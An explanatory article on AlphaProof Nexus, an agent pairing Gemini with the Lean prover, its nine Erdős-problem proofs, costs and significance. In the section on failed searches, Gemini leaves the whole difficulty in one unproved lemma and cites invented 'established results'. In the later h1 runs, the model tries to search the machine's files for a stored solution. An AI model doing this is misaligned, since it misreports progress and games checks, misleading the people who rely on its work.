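| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 136 |
| 4 | 66 | 2,145 |

Since A comes from infinitely many vertices, no finite number of sets in general position is enough.

The number of sets needed for k points of A grows slowly with k. The vertex counts in the table grow roughly like r!, so k points that come from a complete graph need at least a constant multiple of log k/log log k sets. Repeatedly taking out half of the remaining points shows that about log₂ k sets always suffice.

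### An earlier theorem that implies the answer

The catalogue entry for Problem 846 refers to Problem 847, the same question about whole numbers, with progression-free sets in place of sets in general position. Reiher, Rödl and Sales proved in *Colouring versus density in integers and Hales-Jewett cubes* (2023) that the answer to Problem 847 is no. For any μ below 2/3, they constructed an infinite set of whole numbers that is not a finite union of progression-free sets, although every finite subset has a progression-free part containing at least a fraction μ of its members. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 847* gives the result only for μ below 1/2.

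Reiher and colleagues derived this result from a more general theorem about cubes, and that theorem answers Problem 846. The result itself does not answer the problem directly, because it concerns whole numbers, which all lie on one line.

The n-dimensional cube in their theorem consists of all strings of n digits from 1 to 3. For n = 2 it is a noughts-and-crosses board:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | 13 |
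| 21 | 22 | 23 |
| 31 | 32 | 33 |

A combinatorial line consists of three strings in which some positions stay fixed and all the others run through 1, 2, 3 together. The rows, the columns and the diagonal 11, 22, 33 are combinatorial lines. The diagonal 13, 22, 31 is not one, because one digit rises while the other falls. It is still a quasiline, meaning that in each position the three digits are all equal or all different.

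The Hales–Jewett theorem states that if we colour a cube of large enough dimension with r colours, some combinatorial line is monochromatic. The full cube does not work for Problem 846 because, by a theorem of Furstenberg and Katznelson, any fixed positive share of its points contains a combinatorial line once the dimension is large enough. For every r and every μ below 2/3, Reiher and colleagues therefore selected a part of the cube that still has a monochromatic combinatorial line in every colouring with r colours, but where any set of points has a subset with no quasiline that contains at least a share μ of the set.

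We project such a part of the cube into the plane by choosing a plane vector for each of the n positions, multiplying each vector by the point's digit in that position and adding the results. Three collinear points stay collinear, and for almost every choice of vectors, no other three points become collinear. Three collinear points of the cube always form a quasiline, because wherever their digits differ, the middle point has a 2 and the outer points have a 1 and a 3. A set without quasilines therefore becomes a set in general position.

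For each r, this gives a finite set of points that we cannot split into r sets in general position. We then place one such set for each r in the plane so that no line passes through three points unless all three come from the same set. Their union shows that the answer to Problem 846 is no.

This argument is harder than the one with graphs because selecting the right part of the cube takes an elaborate method called partite construction, but it gives any share below 2/3 instead of 1/2. No counterexample can have a share above 2/3. Every counterexample contains three points on a line, since otherwise it would be in general position, and a subset in general position can include at most two of those three.

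### Who answered the question first

An internal OpenAI model also found a counterexample, which Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant published in February 2026 in *On infinite sets with no 3 on a line*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Erdős publishes the question |
| November 2023 | Reiher, Rödl and Sales release their theorem, which appears in a journal in 2024 |
| 16 January 2026 | The copy of the catalogue entry lists no solution |
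| Early February 2026 | Google DeepMind takes the 353 Lean statements for its run from Formal Conjectures |
| February 2026 | Putterman and colleagues release the proof by OpenAI's model |
| 21 May 2026 | The AlphaProof Nexus preprint appears |

Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say when their proof was announced on Bloom's site or claim to have been first. They describe the OpenAI discovery as independent. The announcement is post 4447, and those for Problems 125 and 138 are posts 5110 and 5314, so it probably came before both.

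The theorem from 2023 matters more than which of the two companies came first. Rödl, who had helped to pose the question, also helped to prove that theorem. Participants in the discussion on Bloom's site pointed out that the answer follows from it by a projection, as Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge. Putterman and colleagues describe their own result as a new proof. The catalogue listed Problem 846 as open when AlphaProof Nexus attempted it, but the hard part of an answer was already in print. AlphaProof Nexus contributed a much simpler proof.

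## How did AlphaProof Nexus find the proofs, and what did each cost?

AlphaProof Nexus combines a language model with the Lean compiler. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof, Lean returns any errors, and Gemini revises the proof until it has no gaps. The simplest version, the basic agent, only repeats this cycle. The full agent, which found the nine proofs, also uses a second theorem prover and a shared pool of unfinished proofs. When Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran both versions on the nine problems, the basic agent solved all of them too, usually at lower cost.

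### The basic agent

The agent starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the term "proof sketch" for such a file, which has a fixed statement and a proof that may still have gaps. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit. It can write the proof and add definitions and lemmas, but it cannot change the theorem. For a yes-or-no question, it can also edit the answer.

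The agent works in episodes, each a single conversation with Gemini:

1. Gemini reads the sketch and reasons about the problem in ordinary language.
2. It replaces a passage of the file with new Lean code.
3. Lean compiles the file and returns any errors.
4. Gemini corrects the errors or extends the proof, repeating steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. When Gemini ends the conversation, a separate program, SafeVerify, compares the file with the original.

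SafeVerify rejects the file if the theorem has changed or the proof relies on a forbidden axiom. The agent then returns to the previous sketch. If the file passes and contains no `sorry`, the search ends. If gaps remain, Gemini adds a comment with its findings from the episode, and the next episode starts from that sketch.

These comments are Gemini's only memory, because nothing except the file passes from one episode to the next. Programmers call this cycle a Ralph loop, after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. Several copies of the loop can run in parallel without exchanging information, and all stop as soon as one finds a proof.

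The team also uses the prompt to encourage Gemini. They remind it that George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework, and ask it to work as if there were no next session.

### What the full agent adds

The full agent can send any gap in a sketch to AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. AlphaProof searches through sequences of Lean steps and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof shows that the sketch depends on a false lemma. To save computing power for Gemini, the team ran AlphaProof in a low-compute mode, without the extra training it can do on variants of a hard problem. The agent stores every result, so it never sends AlphaProof the same gap twice.

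The other addition is the pool, a database where ten copies of the loop, running at once, store their sketches. A new episode can start from any copy's sketch, and the prompt also includes two others as inspiration. The agent sometimes adds a random instruction, such as combining earlier ideas or trying something completely new. This approach comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model keeps modifying the best programs found so far.

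AlphaEvolve relies on a numerical score for each program, such as its running time. Lean provides no such score for an unfinished proof. The full agent therefore has a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank seven sketches at a time by how plausible, clear and original they are. From many such rankings it estimates a strength λ for each sketch and converts it into a rating like those in chess:

Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀ λ

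If one sketch is 400 points above another, it has ten times the strength and should rank higher about ten times out of eleven.

To choose a starting point for the next episode, the agent takes the 64 highest-rated sketches and rescales their ratings to a number q between 0 and 1. It then picks the sketch with the largest value of

q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where v is the number of times it has already chosen that sketch and V is the total for all 64. Suppose V is 400. A sketch with q = 0.9 that the agent has chosen 39 times gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. A sketch with q = 0.5 that it has chosen only four times gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the agent tries this one next. The formula favours promising sketches but keeps the agent from spending its whole budget on variations of one idea.

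An episode includes up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof. In the run on all 353 statements, the team ended a search if 3,000 episodes had produced no proof.

### An episode on problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues published a condensed record of one episode on problem 125, which asks whether the sums of certain base-3 and base-4 numbers have positive lower density. The accompanying sample prompt includes three earlier attempts, rated 1505, 1480 and 1520. These ratings are so close that the highest-rated attempt, with a 40-point lead over the lowest, should rank above it only about 56% of the time.

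The current sketch in that prompt had the wrong answer. It assumed that the lower density was positive and left the proof of this claim as a single gap, which nobody could have filled because the claim is false.

| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini reasons about the problem | 5 min 3 s | It decides that the lower density is 0 |
| Gemini edits the sketch | 3 s | The proof now depends on four lemmas |
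| AlphaProof tries the four lemmas | 10 min 1 s | It proves three bounds but not the main lemma, that the density is 0 |
| Gemini reasons about the failure | 1 min 35 s | It concludes that the main lemma is too large a step |
| Gemini edits the sketch again | 4 s, then four more edits | Three lemmas replace the main one |
| AlphaProof tries the new lemmas | 2 min 40 s | It proves all three |
| Gemini writes a summary | 54 s | The proof passes the final check |

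One of the three new lemmas states that some power of 3 is arbitrarily close, in relative terms, to some power of 4. Another states that the sums leave gaps at the scale of such a pair, and the last derives the density from these two facts. AlphaProof could not prove the main lemma in ten minutes, but it proved all three parts in less than three minutes. Gemini supplied the mathematical idea by dividing the lemma this way, and AlphaProof filled in the details.

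The timed steps add up to about 20 minutes, but the whole search took longer, since this episode could use earlier attempts in the pool.

### How the failed searches went wrong

To see why most searches failed, the team examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the unsolved problems.

Many of these sketches left the whole difficulty in one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` in place of a proof. The rest of the file derived the theorem from that lemma. A sketch for Goldbach's conjecture could do the same by assuming that every even number n ≥ 4 has a prime p for which n − p is also prime. The file would look almost finished but contain no progress. The old sketch for problem 125 had this fault too.

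The team explicitly told Gemini not to do this, but it still did. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which rated the sketches, was told to mark down any that left the central idea unproved, yet such sketches were among the highest rated. The agent tends to start from highly rated sketches, so these mistakes probably wasted later episodes too.

In several other cases, Gemini left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature. The team looked for these results and found that Gemini had invented them. A reader of an ordinary written proof might accept such a citation, but Lean accepts a lemma only with a proof. An invented result can therefore waste computing time, but it cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

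### How four agents compared on the nine problems

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested which parts of the full agent had been necessary. They compared it with the basic agent, the basic agent plus AlphaProof, and the basic agent plus the shared pool. All four agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs.

For the two agents with a pool, the team made ten attempts at each problem, with ten copies of the loop in each attempt. For the two without a pool, it ran 100 separate copies per problem and afterwards divided them into groups of ten. A group counts as successful if any of its copies found a proof, which makes it comparable to one attempt by an agent with a pool. Every search had a 48-hour limit.

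The table gives the share of attempts, or of groups of ten, that succeeded. The last column gives an approximate upper limit on the average cost of a successful search for any of the four agents.

| Problem | Basic | Basic + AlphaProof | Basic + pool | Full | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | Under $700 |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | Under $450 |
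| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Under $300 |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% | Under $800 |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | Under $400 |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% | Under $1,200 |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | Under $350 |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Under $25 |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | Under $350 |

The basic agent solved every problem at least once, which surprised the team. They had chosen the full agent for the main run because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the improvement to better language models and to the value of Lean's error messages.

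The team compared costs in detail on six problems: 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 125, 138 and 152. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the other four. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made it more efficient on 12(ii) and 125 but had little effect on the rest.

The pool helped only when it coordinated several copies of the loop. With a single copy, the full agent did worse than the basic agent, which continues from its last sketch. Running three or six copies instead of ten made the full agent cheaper on the easier problems but no better on the hardest.

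Ten attempts per problem are too few for firm conclusions about small differences. On problem 125, the full agent succeeded in five of ten attempts and the basic agent in one of ten groups. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about 14% of the time. The result for problem 152 is clearer. The basic agent succeeded eight times and the full agent once, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

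The choice of problems also favours the full agent, because the comparison includes only problems it had already solved. It may have been lucky with 152, which it solved in only one of ten later attempts. Based on its success rates, we would expect a single new attempt at each of the nine problems to solve about seven. The team did not run the basic agent on the 344 statements on which the full agent failed, so we don't know whether it would have solved any of those.

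No version tested without Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of the nine problems. The team ran the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 100 copies per problem and a 24-hour limit. It also tested AlphaProof combined with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and AlphaProof alone with about 64 hours of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

### What the costs include

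The team calculated costs from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro as $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million tokens of stored input that the model rereads, and $12 per million tokens of output. At the output price, $300 would buy 25 million tokens of output, with no money left for input.

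These prices apply to prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. For longer prompts, input costs twice as much and output costs 1.5 times as much. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the lower prices throughout, so they may have underestimated the cost of searches with very long files.

The cost for a group of copies is the total they had all spent by the time one found a proof. Costs varied widely, especially for 12(ii) and 152. Some successful searches cost well over $1,000, and the slowest took around 40 hours. By contrast, 741(ii) cost less than $25 on average with every agent. Its proof needs only one explicit set and some simple checks.

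The costs exclude AlphaProof, which the team estimates at about $60 per problem. This adds little to a search that costs several hundred dollars. For 741(ii), $60 would be more than twice the other costs, although an easy problem presumably needs less AlphaProof time than average.

The cost figures also leave out failed attempts at the same problem. The full agent's average for problem 152 is the cost of its one success and excludes its nine failures. If each failure cost as much as the success, the proof cost ten times that average. On problem 125, the same correction doubles the full agent's cost but multiplies the basic agent's by ten. Counting failures would therefore strengthen the case for the full agent on 125 and weaken it on 152.

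"A few hundred dollars per problem" is the cost of finding a proof once somebody knows which problems are within reach. By far the largest omission from that figure is the search over the 344 statements that the full agent did not solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this a significant investment but do not publish the amount. A rough estimate can start from the full agent's average of $317 per success on five of the problems, which Moalla and colleagues derived from the published results. If each failed search also cost $317, the failures came to about $109,000, or $12,000 for each of the nine answers. The real amount was probably higher, because a search stops early if it succeeds but otherwise continues to the limit of 3,000 episodes.

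Adamczewski and Bloom included the failures in their calculation for FrontierMath Erdős. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost of a solution is roughly $10,000. Their problems were harder on average and their model was newer, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Further attempts solved three more of the benchmark's 68 problems. Two conjectures were solved in only one of three attempts, and four of the solutions cost more than $300, so a larger budget leads to more proofs.

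A fixed spending limit makes such calculations possible even if a team publishes no other cost data. *FrontierMath Erdős* used a fixed limit, and so did *OEIS Open* (2026), which tested a simple agent on conjectures about integer sequences with a limit of $50 per conjecture in the full set.

### Later runs on the same problems

In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, tested whether an improved simple loop could replace the full agent. Their system, h1, resembles the basic agent but also lets the model search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code without changing the main file. After a failed submission, a separate call to a language model condenses the conversation into notes for the next round.

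The team used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to make 16 attempts at each of six problems: 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 125, 138 and 152. The model had no internet access, so it could not look up the published proofs. In some runs it tried to use Lean to search the computer's files for a stored solution. The team then stated in the prompt that the files contained no solutions.

The next table leaves out problem 125, which h1 never solved.

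| System | Success rate on five problems | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic agent, groups of three | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full agent, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

Including failed attempts raises h1's average cost only to $138. Moalla and colleagues could not make the same correction for AlphaProof Nexus because the costs of its failed attempts have not been published. They also had to reconstruct the starting files from the proofs that Google DeepMind released, so the conditions may have differed slightly.

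The full agent solved problem 152 in one of ten attempts. Running six h1 attempts in parallel had a 94% success rate and cost an average of $535, including failures.

All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended because Lean repeatedly timed out and h1 could not recover. They are therefore weak evidence on whether a simple loop can find the proof, and the basic agent had already found it at least once. With these failures included, h1 solved 66 of 96 attempts (69%), compared with 43 of 60 (72%) for the full agent. The full agent's remaining advantage over h1 comes entirely from problem 125.

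The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Moalla and colleagues compared one-line instructions with detailed ones that describe the tools, forbid cheating and tell the model not to give up just because a problem is open. With a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with the detailed instructions did better on the six problems than six attempts with the short ones. Some of the basic agent's success may also come from its long prompt, which includes the story about Dantzig.

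Moalla and colleagues then ran h1 with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 other open statements from Formal Conjectures, and it settled eight. One was the statement that W(k)/2^k tends to infinity, another variant of problem 138. Campos and colleagues had already proved it in August, and the new proof is in Lean.

Simple loops have also become very cheap to run on competition problems. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small model that anyone can download, to prove 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failures. They did not try the nine Erdős problems, of which the smaller Gemini models had solved none.

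## Do the proofs answer what Erdős asked, and how much do they matter?

As far as anyone can tell, eight of the nine proofs answer questions that Erdős asked, and the ninth answers Tenenbaum's version of problem 26. For 125 and 741(i), whether the proofs answer his question depends on what he meant by "density", and the system's first answers used a different meaning. It is harder to say how much the nine matter. Specialists had worked on some of the questions for years, but most of the proofs are short, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems.

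### From the Lean statement to the intended question

A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement is true, but people must still judge whether that statement is the intended one, and even a careful team can get this wrong. In the same project, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, about whether two classes of functions on a group are the same. The system solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample to the intended version on a group with three elements, and the system proved that the counterexample was correct.

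After each solution, experts on the team compared the Lean statement with Erdős's original question. Five of the paper's authors, including the Aarhus mathematician Gergely Bérczi, selected problems and validated the solutions.

This check was not independent, because five of the paper's authors also co-wrote the paper on Formal Conjectures, the source of the Lean statements. One of the five helped to validate the solutions. But the statements are public, so anyone could compare them with Bloom's catalogue, and Bloom himself noticed the problem with 741(i).

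The team had another safeguard for the conjectures about integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition gives the first few terms of the published sequence. This would catch a definition that gives 1, 2, 4, 9 when the sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8. A similar test could catch a wrong definition of the van der Waerden numbers, since W(3) must be 9. But no calculation can show which kind of density Erdős meant.

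Lean also doesn't guarantee that a prose proof is correct. Six of the authors wrote the prose versions, with some help from drafts the agent generated. Four of the nine, for problems 12(ii), 26, 152 and 741(ii), contain small slips. The theorems are still true because Lean checked separate proofs, but anyone learning the arguments has to read the prose as critically as any other mathematical text.

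### What "density" meant in 125 and 741(i)

The Lean statements of problems 125 and 741(i) originally used natural density, and the system proved that the answer to both was no. The statements were then changed to use lower density in 125 and upper density in 741(i), and the system solved the new versions too.

For problem 125, the first "no" was a weak result because a set can lack a natural density without ever becoming rare. The set of numbers with an odd number of digits is an example. The first answer left open whether the sums of base-3 and base-4 numbers become rare. The second answer shows that they do at some scales, which rules out the bound on the k-th sum that Erdős wanted to prove. It also implies the first answer, since a set with lower density 0 cannot have a positive natural density.

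For 741(i), the correction reversed the answer. The question is whether we can always split a set A so that both parts keep sumsets of positive density. With natural density, the answer is no, and the basis that OpenAI's model found for 741(ii) is a counterexample. For each Q = 1, 5, 25 and so on, this basis has a member 4Q that is needed for every sum from 9Q to 10Q − 1. However we split the basis, one part lacks 4Q for infinitely many Q. For each of these Q, that part has no sums from 9Q to 10Q − 1, so it has equally many sums below 9Q and below 10Q. If its sumset had natural density d, these two counts would be about 9Qd and 10Qd for large Q, so d would have to be 0.

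With natural density, 741(i) would therefore have almost the same solution as 741(ii). Erdős published the two questions together and believed he could nearly construct the basis for the second, so he is unlikely to have asked the first if he meant natural density. This supports Bloom's view that he meant upper density.

The next table shows how the answers depend on the meaning of "density".

| Kind of density | 125: Do the sums have positive density? | 741(i): Can both parts always keep sumsets of positive density? |
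|---|---|---|
| Natural | No | No |
| Lower | No | Yes |
| Upper | Unknown | Yes |

The answer to 741(i) is yes for both lower and upper density, so it doesn't matter much whether Bloom guessed exactly what Erdős meant. The interpretation matters more for Problem 125, which is still open if Erdős meant upper density.

The system had to find new proofs after the questions were changed, and each question counts only once among the nine, so the changes did not inflate the total. The correction also made the result for 125 stronger. Tsoukalas and colleagues present the episode as a benefit of the method, since an unexpected proof exposed an ambiguity that people had overlooked.

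### Reasons to think the nine matter

The nine answers came from a list of 353 statements that the team had not chosen for how likely they seemed to be solved. Earlier announcements were often much less careful. In autumn 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Tao and Bloom then pointed out that the model had only found already published solutions, as heise's *Creative solution* recounts.

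A team led by Google DeepMind had also published a systematic search in January 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, the team used Gemini to examine 700 conjectures that Bloom's catalogue listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The rate of new solutions was about 0.6%, compared with 2.5% in May, but the two lists are not directly comparable because the May list included only problems already stated in Lean.

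Computer-checked proofs also save other mathematicians a lot of work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will. To trust one of the nine answers, a reader only has to understand a statement of a few lines, because Lean has checked the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification as a filter, so that experts spend time only on proofs known to be correct.

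Mathematicians had also worked hard on some of the questions without answering them. Erdős asked several times for a better construction in problem 12, and four mathematicians published partial results on it between 2001 and 2016. On problem 125, Melfi and Hasler spent years improving a lower bound. In comments he and colleagues made when the paper came out, Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, described some of the results as real progress on small questions that researchers had tried and failed to answer. He added that this was his impression of how other mathematicians had reacted, since he is not an expert in these fields.

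*Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 8 October 2026, together with a commentary. According to 张 (2026), in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the commentary's message was that the era of AI for research-level mathematics has arrived. This judgement is about AI in general and would hold even if none of the nine questions were important. The paper also covers 44 conjectures about integer sequences, a faster convergence rate for an optimization method and a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. Its publication in a leading journal is therefore good evidence that the method matters, but weaker evidence that the nine answers do.

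Schmitt also praised the team for publishing every proof in both prose and Lean, but objected that outsiders cannot use AlphaProof Nexus itself. Moalla and colleagues have since partly addressed this by proving five of the nine results again with their own system and the same Gemini model.

### Reasons for doubt

Many of the proofs needed only a small step beyond published work. A minor change to the 1970 construction would have answered both parts of problem 12. For problem 125, Hasler and Melfi had carried out the decisive step once, and the new proof repeats that step. The answer to problem 846 follows from a 2023 theorem, and the proof for problem 138 takes about ten lines.

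The shortness of a proof is a weak objection on its own, because an idea can be hard to find but easy to check. Hasler and Melfi did not see that repeating their own method would settle the question. It matters more whether anyone had seriously looked for a proof. There is good evidence that people had for 12 and 125, and some for 152, where O'Bryant had improved the bound on the number of runs. For the variants under 26 and 138, there appear to be no published attempts. A question's age alone does not show that it is hard, because it can also stay open for 30 years if nobody works on it.

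The need to write everything in Lean also affects which problems a system can solve. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance problem, also posed by Erdős. The AI-generated solution took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. AlphaProof Nexus had little chance of finding such a proof within its budget. Its nine proofs all use elementary tools, such as remainders, counting arguments and colourings. The run on the 353 statements was therefore largely a search for elementary proofs that people had missed. It found nine, and we cannot tell how many of the other 344 statements also have one.

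Tsoukalas and colleagues say openly that the system still cannot solve most Erdős problems, and that questions requiring a whole new theory are even further beyond what it can do.

Press reports sometimes made the result sound bigger than it was. SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026) refers to nine of "the 353 Erdős problems", which implies that there are only 353, but Bloom's catalogue has more than 1,200. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems that the system resolved unambiguously, including Problem 125.

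For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre by August 2026. The unit distance problem is almost certainly one of them, so at most four of the other problems AI had solved met his standard. At least five of the nine answers therefore fall short of it, and probably more.

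Overall, Schmitt considered the work an interesting data point in May but much less relevant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He is connected to the team through Bérczi, who, according to Aarhus University, helped develop another AI system for mathematics in a project Schmitt leads. If this connection influenced Schmitt's judgement, it probably made him more favourable to the paper.

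### Other AI results on Erdős problems

By the time of the preprint, AI solutions to Erdős problems were no longer unusual. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. A second AI tool, Aristotle, checked the proof. Another user solved problem 281 with GPT-5.2 the same month. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described the problems language models had helped solve by then as "minor longstanding problems".

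Problem 1196 attracted more attention. It concerns the possible size of sets such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, solved it with ChatGPT, and professional mathematicians, including Tao, helped turn the solution into a paper. Nature (2026) reported that the strategy surprised specialists, unlike the strategies in other AI solutions. Earlier researchers had first translated the problem into a continuous one, where calculus applies. According to a comment quoted by heise, ChatGPT worked with whole numbers throughout and used existing tools from discrete mathematics.

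In problems 12 and 125, AlphaProof Nexus followed the same general route as earlier researchers and went a little further. The AI that worked on problem 1196, which is not one of the nine, took a route that specialists had neglected, which suggests more strongly that AI can contribute ideas of its own.

On 20 May, the day before the AlphaProof Nexus preprint appeared, OpenAI announced its solution to the unit distance problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, a three-by-three grid of points with unit spacing has 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, using ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the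 problem before.

Nine mathematicians commented on the proof when OpenAI released it. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it a "really impressive piece of work". OpenAI published these comments in its own announcement, and Tsimerman took a job at the company two months later. But other mathematicians soon confirmed the proof's importance by using it. Within weeks they had improved the result, and a group that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous conjecture by Erdős.

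None of the nine answers has had an effect comparable to that of the unit distance proof. An August 2026 article in Quanta Magazine calls that proof the first historically significant one from an AI model and covers the nine in a single sentence.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched on 1 September 2026, combines the strict checking of the May run with a harder list of problems. Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 statements, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

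Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with more money. The next table combines these with the official run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

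Most of these solutions cost about as much as the ones AlphaProof Nexus found in February, although Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty. In about half a year, a few hundred dollars had become enough to solve much harder problems. Epoch AI spent far more on failed attempts, which this comparison leaves out. All attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

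Adamczewski and Bloom record that 17 of the 68 remaining problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released earlier that month.

Bloom once hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure Erdős problems and leave a core of difficult ones. Most of the nine solved problems were among the more obscure ones. But AI has now also solved a quarter of the problems he selected as the core.

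### AI mathematics since May

OpenAI's October release went far beyond Erdős problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses from the first days. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and singled out a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had already certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) when Prensa Libre's *Un empleado de Anthropic dice haber usado la IA* (2026) reported it as a claim that would take some time to verify.

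This progress has changed how some mathematicians spend their time. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries to solve them because "there is no point anymore". Tao has also stepped away from the community around Bloom's site to focus on other work. He warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter and how to present them.

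In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal warned that the goals of AI companies clash with those of mathematicians, according to ABC Color's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026). Schmitt reports that some colleagues object to companies using open problems for publicity and fear that badly written, opaque solutions could hold mathematics back. He disagrees with them because he regards mathematical questions as common property and expects future models to explain their results better.

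The nine proofs give little reason to worry about opaque solutions. Most are no more than a few pages long, and other mathematicians could build on them quickly, as Bloom did when he extended the proof for problem 138 to progressions of different lengths.
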